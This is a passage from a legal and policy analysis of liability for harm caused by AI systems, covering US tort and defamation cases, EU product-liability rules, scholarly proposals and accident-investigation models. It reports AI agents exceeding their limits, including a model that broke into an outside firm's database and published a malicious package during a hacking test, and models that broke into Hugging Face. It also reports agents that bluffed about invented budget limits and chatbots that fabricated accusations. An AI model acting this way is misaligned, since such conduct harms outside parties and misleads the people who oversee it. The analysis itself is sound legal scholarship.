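Lawyers in the chatbot cases can argue in the same way about how to describe the harm. The father of Mathias Habib, the boy in Lebanon, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek idea of living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Nobody at OpenAI could have foreseen a death connected with Greek philosophy. But the risk that long conversations with a chatbot might deepen a teenager's despair is much easier to foresee, and OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. The plaintiffs' broader description seems more relevant, since a precaution such as an age limit or a break in a long conversation works whatever the topic.

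If a court describes the harm too broadly, however, every harm is foreseeable. Any developer knows that its chatbot will sometimes produce something harmful, so a court that required only foreseeability would in effect be imposing strict liability. The requirement of breach prevents this, because the victim must also identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. A developer that foresaw a risk and dealt with it sensibly should therefore win.

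*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, a law article about AI agents, proposes changing the rules in favour of people who suffer personal injury. It argues that AI is unpredictable because developers have often put accuracy and efficiency ahead of making systems understandable, so they should not benefit from that unpredictability when a court decides whether they owed a duty of care. Courts would still limit liability by examining the facts closely when they consider breach and causation.

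The article's explanation of unpredictability is too hard on developers. Research on the inner workings of neural networks suggests that nobody yet knows how to build a similarly capable chatbot whose behaviour engineers can work out from its weights. But a developer can still test a system for longer, restrict what it can do or delay its release. A company that knows it cannot predict how its product will behave has more reason to take those precautions, much as the asbestos manufacturers had a duty to investigate what they were selling.

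Foreseeing what a user will do is a separate problem. American law does not generally require one person to control another, though there are exceptions. In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. No settled rule gives chatbot companies the same duty. If OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account, as the Tumbler Ridge families say, such a rule would give them a stronger argument than the plaintiff in Florida. OpenAI could not claim that it had no sign of danger, although it might still argue that it could not have identified the victims.

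### The European rules

People injured by AI in Europe will soon find it easier to get compensation. The EU's product-liability rules date from 1985 and were revised in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software and AI. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) compares an app seller's position with a kettle maker's. An app seller can be liable without being at fault, and a missing security update can count as a defect while the seller still controls the software.

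The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown that it is likely. The company then has to disprove it. The presumption could matter a great deal for trained networks, because even their makers may be unable to explain a particular output.

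The directive still lets a company escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, unless the country concerned has excluded this defence. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. A developer would find the defence hard to use for sycophancy or reward hacking, because researchers have published so much about both.

The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. The two would have worked differently.

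| | Revised Product Liability Directive | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Due to apply from 9 December 2026 | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Does the victim have to prove fault? | No, but the victim has to prove a defect | Usually yes |
| Help with proof | Courts can order disclosure and presume a defect or causal link | Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI and presumed that a proven fault led to the AI's output |
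| Who could claim | Individuals | Individuals and companies |
| Harm covered | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data | Any harm covered by a country's own rules on fault |

The withdrawal leaves gaps in who can claim and for what losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money. The security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered could not use the revised directive either, because only individuals can claim under it. The firm would have to rely on national law, which would usually require it to prove that Anthropic was at fault.

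European politicians disagree about whether to fill these gaps. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with agents have drawn attention to harm during testing, before a product is on sale. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability law in an October debate in the European Parliament. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the law to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act. But the Act mainly sets rules for how companies behave and does not give an injured person a general right to compensation.

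The revised directive may also take effect late in some countries. EU members must write it into national law by 9 December, but Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company, so someone in Austria injured by a faulty chatbot in mid-December may have to rely on the old rules, which do not make clear whether software is a product.

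## Legal rules that require intent

Negligence and product liability law can compensate injured people even if nobody intended the harm, but many other legal rules apply only if somebody had a particular state of mind. In Morissette v. United States (1952), for example, a man had collected rusty bomb casings from an air force practice range and sold them for $84. He said he thought the air force had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his theft conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he meant to steal.

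Several American rules work in this way.

| Rule | State of mind required | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Most crimes under the *Model Penal Code* | At least recklessness, unless the statute sets another standard | No conviction |
| Criminal threats | Awareness that people could take the words as a threat of violence | No conviction |
| Fraud | Knowledge that a statement is false, or indifference to whether it is true | The victim may still be able to sue for negligence |
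| Defamation of a public figure | "Actual malice", meaning knowledge that a statement is false or reckless disregard of whether it is | No damages |
| Copyright infringement | None for basic liability, but wilfulness for the highest damages | The statutory maximum falls from $150,000 to $30,000 per work |

AI causes special trouble for these rules because, contrary to the programmed-behaviour view, a harmful output may not lead back to anyone with the required state of mind. If a columnist invents a story that a senator took a bribe, the senator can win damages by proving that the columnist made it up. If a chatbot generates the same story, the senator has to prove that somebody at the company knew it was false or seriously doubted it, though probably nobody there had ever seen it. The senator's reputation may suffer just as much. A publisher could even reduce its legal risk by replacing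 its columnists with a chatbot.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a way to close this gap. In law, an agent is anyone who acts on someone else's behalf. Ayres and Balkin think of AI programs as agents that have no intentions and that create risks for other people. In their view, responsibility always lies with the people or companies that design, train, supply or use the program.

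Courts already have two ways of dealing with thoughts they cannot observe. They can treat someone as intending harm if he was practically certain it would follow, even if he hoped it would not. They can also ignore a person's actual thoughts and compare his conduct with a reasonable person's, as the English court did with the farmer and his haystack.

Ayres and Balkin propose two methods for applying rules that require intent to AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, courts would ask whether the people behind the program had taken reasonable care. The law already holds trustees and others who must put a client's interests first to a higher standard, and a company in that role would have to meet it whether it used staff or software.

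Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that the reason for the intent rules doesn't apply to AI programs. Judges protect honest speakers because a reporter who might lose a lawsuit over any honest mistake about a politician may leave true stories unwritten. A program doesn't fear lawsuits and has no liberty to lose, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

This argument overlooks the developer, which does fear lawsuits. A company that had to pay for every careless error about politicians might stop its chatbot from discussing them at all, and users would lose the accurate answers along with the false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that courts don't excuse a malicious speaker because an audience wanted to listen, but that reply addresses only deliberate lies, not honest mistakes. The Supreme Court based the actual-malice rule on the Constitution, so a state could not simply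 replace it if courts decide that a chatbot's output is the company's speech.

### A chatbot that invents crimes

Ayres and Balkin apply their approach to a case in which a user asks a chatbot to list another person's crimes and it invents some, with dates. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a journalist is supposed to investigate before publishing, whereas a language model predicts text. Many chatbots now search the web first, which weakens the contrast a little. Under the product comparison, the chatbot's designers would have a duty to choose training data with care, filter harmful output, test the system and keep updating it. They might also have to warn users, but a warning would not excuse a careless design.

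If different companies train a model, adapt it and offer it to the public, each company's duty would depend on its role. Users would have duties too. A user who sets out to get damaging claims about a public figure from a chatbot and publishes them would count as acting with actual malice. Anyone else who publishes a chatbot's claims would have to take reasonable steps to check them first.

One of the first court rulings on such a case was Walters v. OpenAI. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money, which was pure invention. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia and lost in May 2025 without a trial. Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, describes the judge's three reasons:

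- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. He had seen repeated warnings, knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and established within 90 minutes that it had done so here.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, either through negligence or through actual malice.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a chatbot it knew would invent things. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every error no matter how hard it tried to prevent it. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. On actual malice, he did not try to rebut an expert who described OpenAI's efforts to reduce such errors as industry-leading.

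Ayres and Balkin published their essay before this ruling. Under their test, unlike the judge's, a public figure would not have to prove actual malice, and OpenAI could not rely so heavily on its warnings. Walters would almost certainly have lost anyway, since he had no damages to recover and identified no safeguard that OpenAI should have added. But a politician whose voters believed a made-up criminal accusation might win under their test but not under the existing one. Goldman points out that judging reasonable care by industry practice is difficult because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets that practice.

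The warnings may also count for less in future. Tedone (2026) notes in *AI one year on* that as people trust chatbots more, it becomes harder to argue that no reasonable user would take an answer as fact.

### When the company has had a complaint

Actual malice may be easier to prove once a victim has complained. Robby Starbuck, an American activist, says he told Google staff in December 2023 that its chatbot was making false claims about him, and wrote to its legal department twice in the summer of 2025. He is suing over 22 later statements, including invented accusations of sexual assault. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused Google's request to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

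At this stage Adams had to assume that the allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that Google did anything wrong. Starbuck must eventually prove that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice, and cannot just attribute it to the company as a whole. Adams thought it possible that those people saw Starbuck's letters and could have acted but did nothing. If Starbuck proves that, the false statements belong in the "known and tolerated" grade. Someone whom a chatbot defames before anybody complains would still have no remedy.

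Starbuck also relies on what Google's AI wrote about itself. He says it admitted to a deliberate, engineered bias against him and to giving 2,843,917 users false information about him. Before any evidence had come in, Adams would not rule out that the AI could examine its own design and report on it accurately. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) argues that such statements are not evidence of the facts, though continuing to publish the claims about Starbuck after executives and lawyers knew of them might show actual malice. The post is surely right about the supposed admissions, because a model's description of itself can be wrong, as it was when the model that added 36 and 59 wrote that it had carried the one.

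A Minnesota case may better test the rules for ordinary victims. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, claims that Google's AI summary contained a false statement that the state's attorney general had sued the company, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result, and it is seeking more than $100 million. Unlike Walters, it can identify a loss, and it may not have to prove actual malice if the court treats it as a private business.

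The law in some other countries depends less on intent. In Hulton v. Jones (1910), a barrister called Artemus Jones sued an English newspaper that had described an invented churchwarden of the same name enjoying himself in France with a woman who was not his wife. The newspaper said it had never heard of the barrister, but the House of Lords upheld his award of £1,750 because readers could reasonably think the article was about him. English claimants now also have to show serious harm to their reputation, which, as Tedone notes, would be difficult if only one person saw the output and did not believe it. In Germany, according to UTS (2026), a Munich court ruled preliminarily that Google is directly responsible for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, and temporarily barred it from repeating the claims.

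### Liability for an employee's acts

An employer has to pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer took every care in choosing and supervising that person. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*. In Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned the rival's bus. The company had given its drivers written instructions not to race or obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay because he was doing its work at the time. If he had hit someone while taking the bus on a private outing, the company would probably have escaped liability.

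The bus company had forbidden what the driver did, so the case resembles a chatbot that offers refunds against its instructions. The usual justifications also fit AI quite well: a business that profits from an activity should bear its risks, and it can do more than a stranger to reduce or insure against them.

However, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out in *Law-Following AI* that vicarious liability applies only when the employee has committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence or fraud. A program with no legal duties cannot commit one. The security firm whose database Mythos 5 entered therefore can't win just by comparing the model to an employee. It would have to show that Anthropic's staff were careless or rely on some other rule. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would create such a rule. It would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some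 injuries to outsiders if the same conduct by an adult human would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime.

### Treating AI conduct as intentional

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay propose sometimes treating an AI system's conduct as intentional and attributing it to the people who deployed the system. They argue that courts use intent to decide who should bear the consequences of an act, and have never needed to look inside a mind to do so. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing employees' knowledge to the corporation.

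Gervais and Nay think Ayres and Balkin underestimate how far judges already depart from real mental states when they assign intent. The criticism seems a little unfair, since Ayres and Balkin also want courts to ascribe intentions. The larger difference is that Gervais and Nay examine how a particular system behaves before deciding whether its conduct should count as intentional.

They ran two experiments to show what such evidence might look like. In one, an agent had to build a working server while the researchers interfered, for example by removing files it needed. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. Without being told to bluff, the agents claimed budget limits that nobody had given them. Judges often infer a person's purpose from such persistence and improvisation. Two set-ups are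 not much evidence about AI in general, but Anthropic's much longer record of the Mythos 5 incident shows similar persistence.

Gervais and Nay propose five factors for courts to weigh. The Mythos 5 incident illustrates how they might apply.

| Factor | What a court would ask | The Mythos 5 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Did the system choose its own methods? | Yes, nobody suggested publishing a malicious package |
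| Persistence | Did it keep adapting to reach its goal? | Yes, over nearly 1,900 actions |
| Reliance | Did its makers design it to win people's trust? | Not relevant to these victims, who were not its users |
| Opacity | Is its behaviour impossible to explain? | Partly, since Anthropic found no single cause in training |
| Context | Was the setting especially risky? | Yes, it was a hacking exercise without the usual filters |

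Opacity is an odd item on this list because a company's inability to explain its system isn't evidence either way about whether the system was pursuing the harmful result. It is a good reason to make the company carry the burden of proof, as the revised European directive allows courts to do.

A court might treat a system's conduct as intentional under one legal rule but not another, for example in a civil case but not a criminal one. Gervais and Nay would not convict a program of any crime, because they think a program cannot deserve blame or suffer punishment in a morally meaningful way. They would ask whether the people who released it were reckless. Someone who releases a trading system knowing that it may learn to manipulate a market could be reckless even without foreseeing how it would do so. Refusing to test the system would not necessarily protect that person, since courts can treat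 deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

They also oppose making AI systems legal persons, partly because that could shift blame away from people who still have control. Delaware may test a version of the idea with a plan, announced by officials in July, to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, Claims Journal (2026) reports. Whether victims could recover anything from such a firm would depend on the money or insurance it was required to hold.

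### Agents that obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to prevent more of the harm in advance by building AI agents that follow a broad set of laws even when their users tell them not to, at least in high-stakes work such as government. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their principals whenever they expect to get away with it. In one of their scenarios, a president orders a team of agents to kill a rival candidate, and they hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

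The programmed-behaviour view fits that killing, because somebody ordered it. But an agent that reliably obeyed the law would also avoid many harms that nobody ordered, such as breaking into an outside company during a test.

Under this proposal, the agent itself would have legal duties but no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that although nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They do not want this to excuse developers or users, who would have a duty to make sure their agents obey the law.

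Some laws would still require a judgement about the agent's state of mind. O'Keefe and colleagues think courts could infer this from outward evidence, as they do with people. A court might presume that an agent knows whatever is in its prompt, or treat the agent's written reasoning as evidence of intent, although O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning may be unreliable.

The Mythos 5 incident shows how serious that problem is. The model said that the internet was simulated, which would make its actions an honest mistake, much like Morissette's about the bomb casings. But Anthropic's replays gave good reason to doubt that this explains what the model did.

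Telling a model to obey the law doesn't ensure that it will. OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 already required its models to comply with applicable laws, but in July 2026 some of them broke into Hugging Face, which would probably be a crime if a person did it. In some settings, O'Keefe and colleagues would require proof that an agent is law-following before anyone may deploy it. That proof may be hard to supply, because developers still struggle to predict how agents will behave outside tests.

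### Where the proposals differ

Suppose a letting company uses an AI agent to answer questions from prospective tenants. The agent's files include a surveyor's report of serious damp in a flat, but the agent tells a woman that the flat is dry. She signs the lease and her furniture goes mouldy. Nobody at the company told the agent to lie, and the company had tested it carefully.

| Proposal | The agent's state of mind | The likely result |
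|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | It has none, but a court may ascribe one | If the standard is reasonable care, as in their defamation example, the company may not have to pay |
| Gervais and Nay | A court may treat the false statement as intentional for this purpose | The company pays, as it would for a lie by a human letting agent |
| O'Keefe and colleagues | A court may infer that it knew about the damp from the files it had read | The agent broke its own duty, and the company may be liable for using an agent that did not obey the law |

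The first two proposals may be compatible here. Ayres and Balkin also say that a company should not owe a lower duty of care because it has replaced a person with AI, which would favour the tenant. They leave courts to choose between negligence and strict liability, and a careful company could be liable only under the second. O'Keefe and colleagues intend their proposal to work alongside rules about who pays.

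### Disowning a chatbot

In a Canadian case, an airline denied responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for travelling after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

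Air Canada argued in Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt could not have known to trust one page more than another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

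The decision does not bind other courts, and it doesn't explain how the chatbot worked. An employee may have typed in the wrong policy, so the case is not evidence that training causes unrequested harm. But Moffatt won without having to prove that anybody meant to mislead him or show how the mistake arose.

California has since barred a similar excuse by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This addresses much of Lewis's worry that companies will blame a "rogue" AI for their own failings.

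Under AB 316, a company sued over damage done by its AI can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that its system did not cause it or that somebody else was partly to blame. If the security firm sued Anthropic in California, Anthropic could not defend itself by arguing that Mythos 5 had chosen its own route to the flag, but the firm would still have to establish a ground for liability.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

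Some philosophers think that the problem extends beyond any particular law. Andreas Matthias named it in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior. The makers of a machine that learns cannot fully do either, so it may do things for which nobody is responsible, and blaming the makers anyway would be unjust.

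Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the commander did not choose these targets. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths.

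Critics reply that lack of control is often a reason to blame someone. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing he cannot predict its targets has made a choice before the weapon does anything. Gervais and Nay similarly look for recklessness in the decision to release a system. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), adds that people can hold each other responsible in several ways, including by demanding an explanation, and not all of them require control over the particular outcome.

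This reply works well when the people in charge knew or should have known of a serious risk, and less well when they took every reasonable precaution. But in that case they may not deserve blame, just as an attentive driver doesn't deserve blame for an unavoidable accident. John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), warns that people may still want somebody to punish. That wish is understandable, especially after something as terrible as Sparrow's bombing, but it doesn't make anyone guilty.

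Much of the dispute becomes easier once blame is separated from two other things people mean by responsibility. One is compensation, which the law can require from someone who did nothing wrong, such as the careful blasting firm. If a victim of AI is not compensated, the cause may be a choice by legislators, such as the European decision to let only individuals claim.

The other is the duty to repair, which means stopping the system, correcting what it said, telling the victims and finding out what went wrong. This duty falls on whoever can do those things, whether or not they were at fault. The Munich court could bar Google from repeating the false claims without finding out whether anyone at Google had meant to make them. Only Anthropic could tell the Philadelphia police where the false tip had come from, whether or not anyone at the company had meant to send it.

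In a few cases, there may therefore be a responsibility gap in which no one is to blame, but victims could still be compensated and the company could still be held responsible for a faulty system.

### Blame for the nearest human

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. In her analogy, the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

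One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand. They made serious mistakes, which dominated many accounts of the crash. Elish pointed out that, because of automation, they had also had few chances to practise the skills they suddenly needed.

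Criminal law may strengthen this tendency, because it is easier to show what one person was thinking than what a large company knew. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. They alleged she had been watching a television programme, so she may well have deserved some blame. But she had not designed the car or decided to test it on public roads with one person supervising it.

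The same thing can happen in an office. Suppose an insurer uses AI to assess claims and has an employee approve each decision. If she gets 400 decisions in an eight-hour day and takes no breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. She will approve some wrong decisions, and her name will be on them. AB 316 allows evidence about the fault of other people, so the software's developer could still argue that she was at fault.

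## How accident investigators find causes

While prosecutors in Arizona were deciding whom to charge over the fatal Uber crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) was also investigating it. The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents involving aircraft, trains, ships, pipelines and road vehicles, and recommends ways to prevent more accidents. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, its investigations have "no adverse parties" and are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame.

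Blame can end an inquiry too early. Suppose a nurse injects a patient with the wrong drug because two drugs come in nearly identical vials. A court has done its job once it finds the nurse careless, but if the hospital only dismisses her, the vials are still on the shelf and another nurse can make the same mistake. An accident investigator therefore also asks what made the carelessness likely and why nothing else prevented the harm.

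The U.S. Code bars any part of an NTSB accident report from being used as evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages. In Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech, a federal court struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, despite the argument that facts from an investigation are admissible, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. Some courts admit the factual parts of a report, but nothing more, as CSH Law's *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court* explains. Lawyers can still gather the underlying evidence themselves, and the ban does not cover criminal trials.

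### Three models of how accidents happen

Three models of how accidents happen have especially influenced what investigators look for. To see how they differ, suppose a company's AI agent deletes the wrong customer's records.

James Reason, a British psychologist, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every defence has holes, such as an alarm that staff have learned to ignore, but the next slice usually covers them. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are mistakes by people close to the danger. Latent conditions, such as a staffing cut or a badly designed form, may do no harm for years.

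Layered defences are as safe as they seem only if the layers fail independently. Three independent checks that each miss one error in 10 will together miss one in 1,000. But if all three depend on the same assumption, which is wrong one time in 50, and all fail when it is wrong, the chance that an error gets through is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, which is about 21 times as high.

An investigator using Reason's model would list everything that should have protected the customer's records, such as the AI model's training, the prompt, limits on the agent's access and a request for confirmation. The investigator would then find out what weakened each safeguard and whether they shared a weakness. This method suits trained systems well because an investigator can find most of the weaknesses without being able to explain the AI model's weights.

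The American sociologist Charles Perrow was less optimistic about adding defences. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, he argued that accidents are inevitable, though not necessarily frequent, in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in unexpected ways. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one event follows another too quickly or too rigidly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, but the control panel light showed only whether the system had sent the order to close it. Extra safety devices can make such a system more complex, which creates new ways for it to fail.

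The biologist Michael Eisen described a harmless example from 2011, in which two Amazon booksellers used software to price the same out-of-print book about flies. One seller's price was always 0.9983 times the other's, slightly undercutting it, and the other's was always 1.270589 times the first. Both programs worked exactly as their owners had written them, and together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round, enough to take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 rounds. The book's price reached $23.7 million.

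An investigator applying Perrow's theory to the deleted records would ask what other software the agent was interacting with and whether anybody had time to stop it. The theory is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. Other researchers have pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to be both complex and tightly coupled yet have very few accidents. Perrow's warning is probably most useful while a company is still deciding whether to connect a system to others.

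Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a problem of control. In her accident model, STAMP, a safety constraint is a condition that must always hold, such as "no agent deletes a record that has no backup". Accidents happen when nothing enforces the constraint adequately, which can occur even if no part has broken. Software, operators, managers and regulators are all controllers, and each acts on information about the situation that may be wrong or out of date. A controller may fail to act when it should, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.

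An investigator using Leveson's model would ask who was supposed to enforce the rule about backups and what information they had. Training the agent to follow the rule would be a weak fix, because training changes how likely a behaviour is but cannot guarantee it. A database that blocks the deletion of such records would be a much stronger fix.

### The Therac-25

Leveson also co-wrote *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the standard account of one of the best-known software disasters. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some and seriously injuring others. Hospitals had installed only 11 of the machines, according to Feitelson's slides on the accidents. No official body investigated the accidents, so Leveson and Turner worked from public documents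 and could get only partial information about how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed the software.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times as intense at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. The danger was that the intense beam might come on without the target. At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, that happened in four steps:

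1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back and changed it to "e" for electrons.
2. The software had already begun to set the machine's magnets for X-rays. This took about eight seconds, and it missed changes that the operator made during that time.
3. Another part of the program used the corrected entry and put the turntable in the position for electrons.
4. The beam came on at the intensity for X-rays, with no target in its path.

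The screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. Error messages were common, so the operator pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, the unit of dose then in use. Later estimates put the dose the patient received at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the accident.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. Three weeks after the first accident, the same thing happened to another patient at the same hospital. The hospital's physicist and the operator then practised typing the entries until they could trigger the message at will, and found that it depended on how quickly she made the correction.

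The computer had carried out every line of the program as written, but that does not explain why a corrected typing mistake could kill someone. AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had a similar software fault, but independent hardware stopped its beam from firing in a dangerous state. AECL left this hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software instead. Yet its first safety analysis did not cover the software, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, and when patients began to get hurt, AECL assumed that the hardware was to blame. It also told the hospital in Tyler that it knew of no other overdoses, although it had investigated a patient's injury in Ontario the year before.

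Correcting only the typing fault would have left the machine dangerous. In January 1987, a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose because of a different fault. The program skipped a safety check each time a counter, which could hold only the values 0 to 255, returned to zero. The operator happened to press a button at that moment. The eventual remedy included hardware that could stop the beam whatever the software did.

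The Therac-25 does not count as a counterexample to the programmed-behaviour view, because a coding error is an ordinary bug. Leveson and Turner consider such a cause unusual, since most computer-related accidents come from faulty requirements, such as those that omit a situation the program needs to handle. In those cases, even a perfect programmer would produce a dangerous program. In her thirty-year retrospective, *The Therac-25*, Leveson adds that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

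### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

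| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected anyone | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that is not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
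| 1.5 | Switches back to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

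The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators sometimes encountered them and Uber had trained operators to expect them.

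Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The design relied on the operator to take over during that second, but it didn't alert her when the delay began. It also didn't allow hard braking if a collision was unavoidable. The system's braking limit was 7 metres per second squared. From 43 mph (19.3 metres per second), a car braking at that rate needs 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 27 metres, to stop, and only about 22 metres remained. By the same calculation, immediate braking at the limit would have reduced the speed at impact to about 18 mph. The actual speed would have been considerably higher, because the system also limited how fast braking could build up, but any reduction might have helped.

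The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. This tendency gets stronger as the machine improves. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in late 2017.

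Uber's managers had removed or neglected several other protections. Five months earlier, they had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. They had installed cameras facing the operators but rarely looked at the recordings. The company had no overall safety plan for its test programme. It had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

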